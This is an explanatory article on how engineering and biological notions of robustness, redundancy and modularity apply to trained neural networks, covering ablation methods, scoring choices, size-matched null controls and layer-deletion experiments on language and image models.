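# Defining and measuring robustness, redundancy and modularity in trained neural networks

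## What engineers mean by robustness, redundancy and modularity

Robustness, redundancy and modularity are engineering terms for properties that help a machine keep working when part of it fails or its surroundings change. Biologists borrowed the terms to describe cells, immune systems and brains, and researchers now apply them to artificial neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically by fitting them to examples. A trained network can often still give right answers after someone deletes some of its parts. This alone doesn't show that it has spares, backups or separate modules, because each of those words has a specific meaning in engineering and a machine can survive damage for several different reasons.

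### Function and perturbation

*Biological robustness* (Kitano, 2004) defines robustness as the property that allows a system to maintain its functions against internal and external perturbations. To apply this definition, we have to specify both the functions and the perturbations. A phone that survives a fall onto concrete may fail in a glass of water, so calling it robust means little without naming the hazard. If the fall shatters its screen, the phone may still take calls but be useless for reading a map, so whether it counts as robust also depends on which function its owner cares about.

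Ay's mathematical treatment, *Ingredients for robustness* (2020), starts from the premise that robustness always refers to a set of perturbations. Lesne (2008) asks whether physicists' notion of robustness suits living systems, and argues that the meanings of the term depend crucially on what a robust system should withstand.

Kitano's definition also concerns functions rather than states. The tardigrade, a microscopic animal, survives extreme drying by shutting its metabolism down almost completely, and revives when water returns. An observer who looked for steady internal conditions would wrongly call it fragile, because very little inside it stays constant. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a damaged neural network has lost something because its internal activity has changed a great deal. The network may still do everything its users want.

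Kitano listed trade-offs between robustness, fragility, performance and resource demands. A modern airliner with electronic flight controls tolerates gusts and component failures that would have wrecked the Wright brothers' aircraft, but it is vulnerable to a total loss of electrical power, which would not have affected theirs. A system that withstands one class of damage can therefore be vulnerable to another, so a good result on one robustness test does not imply a good result on another.

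### Ways of making a system robust

Engineers use several methods to maintain a function, and these are worth distinguishing because removing a part has different observable effects under each.

The simplest form of redundancy is *copy redundancy*, in which two or more identical parts can each do the job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a twin-engine boat and contrasts it with a boat that has both sails and oars, which are built differently but can each move the boat. This second arrangement is called *degeneracy*, a term that does not imply decay in this literature. *Passive reserve* does not need a second part. For example, a road bridge that can hold more than the weight of its traffic has a reserve that helps without anything having to switch on or move.

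Some methods work by responding to a disturbance or failure. *Feedback* measures the quantity that matters and corrects it, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room, whatever made the room cold. In *active compensation*, the surviving parts change what they do when another part is lost, as the members of a removal crew do when one goes home ill and the rest share the extra lifting. A *fail-safe* gives up the main function to protect a more important one. In a lorry, air pressure holds the parking brakes off against strong springs, so if a hose bursts, the springs apply the brakes. Whether this is robustness depends on the function named, because the lorry can no longer carry goods but will not roll down a hill.

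The remaining methods limit how far a disturbance travels. *Decoupling* puts something between the disturbance and the function, as a car's suspension does between a rough road and the passengers. *Modularity* divides the system into units with few connections between them, as watertight compartments divide a ship so that a hole in one does not flood the rest.

*Cancer as a robust system* (Kitano, 2004) describes modularity as a separation of subunits that stops local damage from spreading or growing. Engineers do not all agree that such separation makes a system more robust. *A network science-based assessment methodology for robust modular system architectures* (Paparistodimou, Duffy and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier design research which found that confining failures to a single module typically makes a system less robust. The two positions are compatible because the benefit of containing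 damage depends on what the damaged module does. Watertight compartments save a ship with a hole in the bow store, but they do not preserve propulsion if the compartment holding the only engine floods.

Engineers also want modules because separate units are easier to manufacture in parallel, test one at a time, repair and replace. Modularity is a matter of degree. Designers group components so that interactions are dense within groups and sparse between them, then score how well the grouping succeeded. Redundancy tends to conflict with modularity because a spare path usually adds a connection, and designers try to limit connections between modules.

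Paparistodimou and colleagues quantified the tension between modularity and robustness in the power, propulsion and cooling systems of a naval ship. They represented the architecture as a graph, with components as nodes and flows of energy or material as links. A function survived if enough connection remained between its sources, such as generators, and its sinks, the equipment at the receiving end. They then disrupted whole modules and recalculated. Redundancy made the architecture more robust and reduced the robustness lost to modularity, presumably because spare paths could maintain the supply when a module failed. However, a high level of redundancy did not do significantly better than a medium one. This result comes from one ship and the plateau may not appear elsewhere, but it shows that redundancy and robustness are separate measurements.

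### Spare copies and parts that merely overlap

Under the international standard ISO 24765, which Paparistodimou and colleagues quote, a system is redundant when it contains extra components that do the same or nearly the same job as others "for the purpose of preventing or recovering from failures". A duplicate that arose by accident therefore doesn't count, even if it would work well as a backup. Since nobody adds spare components to a neural network for this purpose during ordinary training, the definition is useful for neural networks only if we drop the requirement of purpose. Redundancy then means that more than one component can do the same job, so the network can lose one and still do the job.

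Degeneracy needs similar care, because the literature has a loose definition and a strict one. For Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, it is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The genetic code is a familiar case: different sequences of DNA letters specify the same protein. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, ask for more. On their account two components are

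- purely redundant if they have identical functions in every context;
- functionally redundant if they share a single function but become available for it under different conditions;
- degenerate if each has several functions and these coincide in some contexts and differ in others.

Sails and oars fit the loose definition but are a borderline case under the strict one. If both can only move the boat, one in wind and the other in calm, they are functionally redundant. They become degenerate if the oars can also push the boat off from the quay. Whitacre and Bender give the clearer examples of vehicles in a transport fleet that can replace one another only for certain tasks, and employees whose job descriptions overlap. The strict definition is more useful for neural networks, because a component commonly takes part in several behaviours and a replacement that works for one may fail for the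 rest.

Identical parts share their weaknesses, so contaminated fuel stops both engines of the twin-engine boat but does not affect the sails. Overlapping parts can also help one another along a chain. Suppose a restaurant has a waiter who can tend the bar and a barman who can cook. When the cook falls ill, the barman takes over the kitchen and the waiter takes over the bar. The restaurant's dinners then depend on having a spare waiter, even though the waiter cannot cook. Whitacre and Bender call this arrangement networked buffering. Testing the waiter and the cook as a pair would miss it, because the two have no overlap.

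*Degeneracy* (Whitacre and Bender, 2009) provides some evidence that such chains help. It reports simulations of a simplified model of genes and proteins, in which each protein could contribute to at most two traits. In one version the proteins came in groups with identical abilities, and in the other their abilities overlapped only in part, with the same total of abilities in both. The partly overlapping systems coped better with changes in the environment, and their advantage grew as the changes became larger. The model adds up the proteins' contributions and lets proteins switch to whichever task is short of them, so it shows that degeneracy can protect a system that is free to reorganise, but not that it would protect one that can't.

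### Safety factors

Passive reserve has a standard measure, the safety factor:

safety factor = capacity ÷ normal demand

If a bridge would give way under 60 tonnes and its heaviest normal traffic weighs 20 tonnes, its safety factor is 3. A factor of 1 means there is no margin. The calculation needs a capacity and a demand in the same unit, and it covers only the kind of failure that the unit describes, so a factor of 3 against weight does not protect the bridge from a river that washes out its foundations.

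A safety factor also doesn't show how many parts share the load. Suppose the bridge's 60-tonne capacity comes from five equal cables, each able to hold 12 tonnes. With 20 tonnes of traffic, each cable carries 4. If one is cut, the other four carry 5 each. If three are cut, the last two carry 10 each, which is still within their limit. If a fourth is cut, the bridge falls, because one cable cannot hold 20 tonnes. Every cable carries part of the load from the start, and when one is cut, the others take over its share without any mechanism for detecting the loss. An inspector who cut any single cable and saw no change in the traffic might therefore wrongly conclude that it had been idle. A bridge hung from a single cable able to hold 60 tonnes would also have a safety factor of 3, but it would fall when that cable was cut.

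Biologists have worked out such factors for living tissue. *How robust is a neural circuit?* (Sterling and Freed, 2007) treats robustness as the factor by which capacity should exceed normal demand, and estimates it for the retina. The circuit studied runs from the cones, which respond to light, to the ganglion cells, which send signals towards the brain. Each stage represents the visual scene by varying the rate of random events: first the absorption of light by pigment molecules, then the release of packets of chemical transmitter, then electrical spikes. The early stages need high rates because a signal built from few random events is noisy and slow to follow changes. Later stages concentrate the information so that far fewer events can carry nearly all of it, which saves energy because spikes use a great deal. From measurements in the outer and inner retina, Sterling and Freed concluded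 that the safety factors are about 2 to 10, similar to those of other tissues.

The retina has no design specification, so Sterling and Freed had to state what the circuit is for and how much signal that job requires before they could calculate its safety factors. A different account of the job would have given different factors.

### The parts of a neural network

A *weight* is one of the adjustable numbers in a network. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

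output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. A common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. A *layer* is a set of these units that work in parallel and pass their outputs to the next layer.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, so the final list is the sum of the starting values and all the layers' outputs. If one contribution is removed, the others can still reach the final list. An *attention head* moves information between tokens. It computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one, then adds a mixture of their information, weighted accordingly,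 to the current token's list. Layers of ordinary neurons alternate with the attention layers. Some models replace a layer of neurons with several alternative blocks, called *experts*, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. An expert's speciality may not be one a person would recognise.

A *normalisation layer* rescales the list to a standard size before the next layer uses it. If all the numbers in the list shrink by half, the rescaled list is practically the same. So when one large contribution is missing, rescaling usually makes the remaining ones bigger, even though no other component has changed what it does.

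The network's final output is a *logit*, or raw score, for every token that might come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The *training loss* measures how badly the network predicted. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a quarter gives 1.39. Training uses a very large number of examples and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

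Weights, neurons, attention heads, experts and whole layers are *components*, parts that an experimenter can change separately. An *ablation* replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or the value it had on another input, and leaves the network's other weights unchanged. The experimenter then compares the network's score with and without the replacement to see what depended on that component.

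### Parts without a specification

*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2009) says that engineers usually give each component a single function in advance and remove irrelevant interactions, so that cause and effect stay easy to follow. They achieve robustness by adding spares whose behaviour they can predict. In evolved systems, no one has assigned the functions. One component may serve several traits, several components may serve the same trait, and inspecting a component on its own does not show which of its interactions matter.

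It is debatable how much of this vocabulary, developed for designed systems, applies to evolved ones. Stelling, Sauer and colleagues (2004), in *Robustness of Cellular Functions*, argued that biology and engineering use a common set of basic mechanisms in different combinations. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience*, regards the borrowed concepts as useful but simplifying idealizations.

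A trained network is an odd case for either view. People choose much about it, including the number of layers and heads, the training examples and the loss, but usually nobody decides what a given head should do. The loss rewards good prediction across all the examples without specifying which separate functions the network should have, what load each must bear, or what damage it should survive. An engineer can check a bridge's drawings to see whether it has redundant cables, but a trained network has no such drawings. The question is whether experiments on the finished network can establish what its parts do, and which of its functions are at stake, well enough for the engineers' words to be true or false of it.

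## Stating a testable claim and choosing how to damage the network

Nobody can test the claim that a language model is robust until its author says what result would prove it false. For example, other researchers could test, and possibly disprove, the claim that GPT-2-small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, keeps at least 90% of its accuracy on a specific set of 1,000 prompts when we replace the outputs of any two of its 144 attention heads with their averages.

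This version specifies a network, a function (the task, the inputs and the score), a class and size of perturbation, and the loss that counts as failure. It covers every pair of heads, so it doesn't need to specify how likely each perturbation is, but a claim about average performance would.

Small changes to these terms can change the answer. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched computer simulations built from the wiring of the fruit fly's nervous system for small sets of neurons that could still do a task. When they changed only the task, the best sets they found had 155 and 149 neurons. Apart from the input and output neurons, which they always kept, the two sets shared only 3 of 11 neurons. They also counted only runs in which the undamaged simulator did the task, and gave unstable runs the maximum loss instead of discarding them. Both rules suit neural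 networks. A prompt that the intact model gets wrong can't show that a function survived, though the tester should still report how often the intact model succeeds.

### Kitano's formula

Kitano (2007), in *Towards a theory of biological robustness*, turned his earlier definition into a formula:

R = ∫ ψ(p) D(p) dp

p is one perturbation from the stated set, ψ(p) is its probability, and D(p) is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under p. If a perturbation cuts a cell's production of ATP, the molecule that carries its chemical energy, by 20%, then D is 0.8. If performance fails to meet a stated criterion, D is zero. For a finite list of perturbations, the integral becomes a sum.

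Suppose a network usually loses no attention heads, sometimes loses one, and rarely loses two:

| Heads removed | Performance kept | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.0882 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.0060 |

The products add up to 0.994. If the three cases are equally likely, the same network scores (1.00 + 0.98 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.86. (Kitano sets ψ to 1 for every perturbation when all are equally probable, which gives 2.58 here, so we have to divide by the number of perturbations to get a share.)

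Most of the 0.994 comes from cases where the network loses no heads. If we leave those out and rescale the other two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the figure drops to 0.942. The result also depends on the failure criterion. If the task requires at least 70% of normal performance, losing two heads counts as zero, and the equal-weight figure falls from 0.86 to 0.66.

*Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* gives a reason for replacing a measured 0.60 with zero. An animal that can no longer control its body temperature still has a temperature, so a thermometer will give a reading even after that function is lost. Similarly, a network that can no longer answer four-choice questions will still get about 25% of them right by chance. If its accuracy was 80% before the damage, dividing the two accuracies suggests that it kept 31% of its performance. Subtracting 25% from both before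 dividing gives the correct answer, zero.

The probabilities are harder to justify. An engineer can estimate how often a memory chip corrupts a bit, but attention heads have no natural failure rate in ordinary use. The tester therefore has to choose the probability of each ablation, and equal probabilities are no more neutral than any others.

A worst-case measure avoids the problem because it needs no probabilities. The worst case in the table is 0.60, but that number could be an average over many pairs of heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that testing heads one at a time takes a separate evaluation for each. That is manageable for 144 heads, but they form 144 × 143 ÷ 2 = 10,296 pairs. If removing any of 100 pairs destroyed the function and removing any other pair preserved 0.98 of it, the average would still be 0.97,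 and a tester who tried 50 random pairs would miss all 100 destructive ones about six times in ten. The true worst case may therefore be worse than any result in a sample. Mahdavi and colleagues report both the average loss and the fraction of runs that fail, because a low average can hide rare catastrophic runs.

### Choosing a score

The size of the measured loss also depends on the score. Suppose a model must choose between two words, and its logit for the right one is 4 higher than for the wrong one. One ablation reduces this lead to 1, and a second turns it into a deficit of 0.5:

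| Score | Intact | One ablation | Two ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong |
| Logit difference | 4.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Probability of the right word | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

*KL divergence* measures how far the damaged model's probabilities have moved from the intact model's. We calculate p × ln(p ÷ q) for each possible token, where p is the intact model's probability and q is the damaged model's, and add up the results.

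The first ablation removes three quarters of the margin but leaves accuracy unchanged. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the first component did nothing and the second was vital. This effect is strongest when the intact model has large margins, because it can then lose much of its margin before any answer changes.

The other scores also have drawbacks. The logit difference compares two named tokens, so it doesn't show when a third token overtakes both. The loss depends only on the probability of the right token, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong ones. KL divergence covers every token but counts improvements as damage. If an ablation corrects one of the model's mistakes, the loss falls and the KL divergence rises. KL divergence is therefore useful for testing whether a component influences the model, but it is a poor test of whether the model still performs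 its task.

Scores can even move in opposite directions. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found ablations of an image classifier that lowered its accuracy while raising the average probability it gave to the right class. They therefore also recorded the rank of the right class among the 1,000 possible ones. Multiplying all the logits by one positive number changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so if the probabilities shift and the ranks don't, the ablation has probably changed only the network's confidence.

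### What to put in a component's place

An experimenter who removes an attention head still has to pass something to the later layers, because a transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. The simple choice is *zero ablation*, which passes on zeros, but the later layers may depend on the head's average output as well as on how it varies between inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both the average and the variation, while *mean ablation* replaces the output with its average and so removes only the variation. If a head's output ranges from 4 to 6 with an average of 5, zero ablation shifts it by at least 4 and mean ablation by at most 1. The average depends on which inputs the experimenter used to calculate it, so the choice of inputs is part of the method.

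*Resample ablation* replaces the component's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. Every replacement is a value the component does produce, but it carries information about the wrong input. *Counterfactual ablation* chooses the other input deliberately, so that it differs only in what the task depends on. This works well for short, formulaic prompts, but much less well for behaviour with no obvious matching input.

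Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a model's performance. *Deletion* removes information the model needed, while *spoofing* inserts information that misleads it. For example, GPT-2-small completes "Mary and John went to a shop, and Mary handed an apple to" with "John". If an attention head's output is replaced with its output on another prompt that names Anna, the model loses information about John and also gains false evidence for Anna. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model relied on the head.

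Their *optimal ablation* reduces spoofing by using the single constant that gives the lowest average loss over the task's inputs. No other replacement that carries no information about the current input can do better on average. Random replacement, for example, amounts to drawing one constant after another, and each of them does at least as much damage as the best one. Li and Janson applied six kinds of ablation to GPT-2-small on prompts like the one about John, and compared the damage, measured against the intact model's predictions:

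| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost nine tenths of the damage under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value and not from the missing information. The ranking of components changed too. This result comes from one task in one small model, and gradient descent finds the constant only approximately. Optimal ablation also has to find new constants for each set of components removed, so searching through many sets takes a lot of compute.

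Optimal ablation gives the lowest damage by design, so it suits measuring how much a model depends on a component's information. It would be the wrong choice for predicting the effect of a fault that makes the component output zero. Zero ablation reproduces that fault, and any spoofing is part of the harm the tester wants to measure.

The choice of replacement can matter much more when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces the rest than when they replace only those few. *Through the Looking Glass* compared zero, mean and resample ablation in both directions. When it removed the chosen components, the three results agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept only those components, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation, 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling. Many of the other components had been lowering the predicted token's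 logit, and zero ablation removed that effect, so the logit could end up higher than in the intact model. A high score in this kind of test therefore doesn't prove that the kept components can produce the prediction on their own.

### Adding noise

An experimenter can also add random noise to an output instead of replacing it. This usually leaves some of the original information in place, so a small effect may mean only that the noise was too weak. Li and Janson compared noise with a constant replacement in GPT-2-XL, using prompts about facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Noise with three times the natural spread, added to the words naming the subject, lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. An optimised constant, which carries no information about the subject, lowered it to 8.7%.

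One can also add noise to a component's weights. The component then still responds to its input, but incorrectly, and the error varies with the input. The right noise strength is hard to choose. *A continuous optimization approach for inferring parameters in mathematical models*, a paper on gene networks, tested several strengths of random noise on the models' parameters. With weak noise, the methods being compared had almost the same robustness, and with strong noise the simulations could break down. Reporting results at several strengths partly solves this problem and leads to the damage curves in the next section.

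Neural networks with different weights can behave identically. For example, if a neuron's function f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone, we can double its incoming weights and its constant, halve its outgoing weights, and get the same output from the network. But adding noise of a fixed size to the weights will affect the two versions differently. Making the noise proportional to each weight avoids this.

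### Activations the network never meets

All these methods can change activations, the numbers that pass between components, to values the network doesn't normally produce. The later layers weren't trained on such values, so their response may reveal little about how the network normally works.

Researchers disagree about whether mean ablation avoids this. *Beyond Importance* (2026) treats it as the standard way to remove a component without such a shock. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that both zero and mean ablation can take activations outside their normal range. A simple example supports the second view. Suppose two neurons together represent the day of the week as seven points around a circle. The average of these points is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day and which the network never produces. An optimal constant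 can also fall outside the normal range, because it is chosen only to give a low loss.

Resampling keeps each replaced part within its own range, but the combination may still be abnormal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a short geometric argument. Suppose a component's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. The same problem arises for nearly every other shape. Grant and colleagues also examined three common interventions on real networks. In each case, the difference between altered and normal activations was larger than the difference between two sets of normal activations.

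They do not conclude that such experiments are invalid. The departure is harmless if the later layers do not respond to the direction in which the activation moved. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that the network never uses in normal operation, particularly if that pathway produces the answer the experimenter predicted.

A tester can at least check for replacements that lie far from a component's normal activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score other models' answers, measures how far each replacement lies from the component's average, relative to the normal spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. That threshold suits a component that outputs a single number, but for a head that outputs 64 numbers, a typical undamaged activation is about 8 from the average on this scale. It would be safer to set the threshold from the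 distances of undamaged activations.

### Random components as a control

Removing ten components might harm a network whichever ten they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, allowed for this when they tested *circuits*, sets of components said to carry out one behaviour, for six tasks in five language models. For each circuit they drew a random set from the remaining components, with the same number of each type, and calculated:

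necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ intact accuracy

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 20) ÷ 80, or about 0.63. Matching the component types is important because an unmatched random set can consist almost entirely of attention heads. This would have happened in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the five models, where whole layers of neurons were about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit.

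Removing circuits made of heads and whole layers did more damage than removing random sets on most tasks. Li and Subramani then added a stricter control by removing the circuits for other tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when they found the circuits with one method, and by 5.4 points more with a second method. The random control showed that these components mattered, but not that they mattered for one task in particular.

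### Size-matched nulls

A random set with the right number of components may still disturb the network by a different amount, because some components have much larger outputs than others. Kousar and Zia devised a control for this using MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, which processes a sequence by carrying a running summary along it. They tested three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B) and two models that use attention without Mamba (Swin-T and DeiT-Small) on all 50,000 images in a standard validation set.

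Mean ablation of a block adds a list of numbers to its output. Kousar and Zia's *size-matched null* adds the same numbers at the same place in the network, but in a shuffled order. If the real ablation adds (3, 0, −4), the null might add (−4, 3, 0). Both lists have a norm, or overall length, of √(3² + 4²) = 5, but the shuffled one is unrelated to what the block computed. A second null flips the signs of randomly chosen numbers, which keeps large changes in their original positions. If the real ablation reduces performance more than its nulls do, the extra damage must depend on what the block computed and not just on the size and place of the disturbance.

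In MambaVision-T there was almost no excess. Removing single blocks lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. The average difference between the nulls and the real ablations was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, which is within the ±0.10 points that Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat as equivalent. The block whose removal did the most damage lowered accuracy by 1.13 points under the real ablation and 1.29 under the shuffled null. This block may simply sit at the most fragile position, though a conventional study would have called it the most important block in the model.

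The other models show that the test can find a difference where there is one:

| Model | Average loss from removing one block (percentage points) | Blocks where ablation and null differ significantly | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

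The *content share* compares the typical difference between ablation and null with the typical damage, after a correction for sampling noise. It is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage from ablating each block and 1 if the differences are as large as the damage. By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T, and DeiT-Small is the exception. Ablating MambaVision's blocks does so little damage that the differences could hardly be large in percentage points.

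A block can still compute something useful when removing it and applying the null give equal results. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together, accuracy fell by 20.58 points, almost seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block separately. Shuffled nulls in the same six places, arranged so that their effects could still add up, lowered accuracy by 7.81 points. The blocks' content therefore mattered a great deal, although the single-block tests had not detected it.

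The nulls also need checking, because a single shuffle can mislead. Three blocks in MambaVision-B seemed to have content-specific effects after one shuffle, but none of those effects remained significant after ten. Shuffling can also do unusual harm by moving large values into places that normally hold small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. This is unlikely to explain the MambaVision results, because sign-flipping gave much the same results as shuffling there. The study covers one family of Mamba models on one image task, with one trained copy of each size, so language models may not give similar numbers. The control would be easy to try on them, since it needs only extra runs of the network.

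### A checklist

1. Write down the network, task, inputs, score, class and size of perturbation, and failure threshold before running the test. If the result is an average, give the probabilities too.
2. Check that the intact network performs the function, and correct for what guessing would achieve.
3. Report the average loss, the fraction of failures and the worst case found.
4. Pair accuracy with a score that registers a shrinking margin.
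5. Choose a replacement that fits the claim, name the inputs it came from, and repeat the test with another kind.
6. Compare the altered activations with undamaged ones.
7. Run random sets matched in number and type, and several size-matched nulls.
8. Remove components in groups before concluding that any of them is unimportant.

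## Measuring how performance falls as parts are removed

A single ablation gives the network's score with certain components removed. A *damage curve* plots that score against the fraction of components removed. To draw one, an experimenter puts the components in some order and removes them a few at a time, measuring the score after each step, until the network has lost its function.

There are two common ways to summarise the curve. One is the *area under the curve*, which is the average score over the whole range of removal, so it is 1 for a network whose score never drops. The other is the fraction of parts removed by the time the score has dropped by a fixed amount, such as 10%. Two networks can have the same area but reach that drop at very different points. Suppose one network loses score in exact proportion to the parts removed, and another keeps a perfect score until half its parts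 are gone and then fails completely. Both have an area of 0.5, but the first has lost 10% of its score after losing 10% of its parts, and the second only after losing half of them. This difference matters to someone who wants to delete a fifth of a network, because the first network would lose 20% of its score and the second would lose none.

### Choosing the order of removal

Suppose only one of a network's 20 attention heads contributes to its performance on a task. If we remove the least important heads first, the score stays perfect until the last head is removed. If we remove the most important first, it falls to zero at once. If we remove heads at random and average over many runs, the contributing head is still present after k removals in (20 − k) ÷ 20 of the runs, so the average score falls in a straight line. But in each run, the score stays perfect until that head is removed, then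 drops to zero. A network with a single point of failure can therefore produce a gradually falling average. Plotting the individual runs as well helps reveal the sudden drops.

Removing parts at random estimates the effect of failures that occur regardless of a part's importance. Removing the least important parts first shows how much of the network someone could delete to save memory. Searching for the most damaging subset shows how few parts an attacker would need to remove to destroy the function.

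Removing components in order of importance can also give misleading results when some are redundant. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. A ranking based on single removals puts both near the bottom, so an experimenter who removes the lowest-ranked components first will delete both early and see a sudden drop. Re-ranking the remaining components after each removal avoids this, but for 144 heads it takes up to 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 evaluations. Searching for the subset whose removal does the most damage is harder still, since there are 134,596 ways to remove just 6 layers from a 24-layer model.

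### Early experiments

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained image classifiers. They mainly studied a 110-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total, much as a transformer's layers do. Deleting one block usually made little difference, and the error rose gradually as they deleted more. When they deleted any one layer from a network without this running total, it did no better than guessing. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that the residual networks tolerated deletions even without *stochastic depth*, a relative of dropout that skips random layers during training.

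Veit and colleagues explained the difference by counting paths. In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block or go round it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and deleting one block leaves 4. A plain chain has only one path, and deleting a layer breaks it. This explains why a signal still gets through a residual network, but it doesn't show that the remaining paths do what the deleted block did, because that block may have added very little.

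Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used damage curves to compare networks that had learned in different ways. They gave some of the training images random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. They silenced units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, since a network that has memorised everything does no better than chance on new ones. The more random labels a network had learned, the sooner its accuracy fell. They also trained 200 networks on correct labels, and those that did worse on new images tended to be more sensitive to the loss of units. A unit's selectivity for one class was a poor predictor of how much damage its removal would do.

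In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed attention heads in an English–French translation model and in BERT, a language model with 144 heads. Removing a single head significantly changed the translation score for only 8 of the 96 heads in the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, and half of those changes were improvements. But when they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could delete only about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance fell noticeably. Kadem and Zheng report that the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most harmful to remove.

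### Deleting layers from language models

The *Tuned Lens* paper repeated the layer-deletion test on transformers in 2023 and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely tokens.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, and also swapped neighbouring layers. In the version published in 2025, they report that the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm. Swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, so their order matters less than their presence. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every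 model. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer converts each token into the form that the rest of the network uses, so without it the later layers lack the information needed to identify the current token.

These were mostly single deletions, and small losses can accumulate quickly. If each deletion preserved 95% of the predictions and the effects multiplied, ten deletions would preserve about 60%. If each preserved 72%, ten would preserve about 4%.

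Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. They chose each block by how similar the model's internal activations were across layers, reasoning that a block that changes them little is probably safe to remove. Then they repaired the damage with a small amount of further training. In some open-weight models, they could remove up to half the layers before scores on common question-answering tests fell much. This result is useful for making smaller models, but it is weaker evidence about robustness because the scores include whatever performance the models regained through retraining.

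Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined what a missing layer does to the layers after it. They ran school maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer, and calculated for every later layer:

relative change = size of the change in the layer's output ÷ size of its normal output

A value of 0 means that the later layer's output did not change. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later layers' outputs considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but it affected the final prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers therefore seem to make separate adjustments to the prediction, so skipping one removes its adjustment and leaves the others mostly intact.

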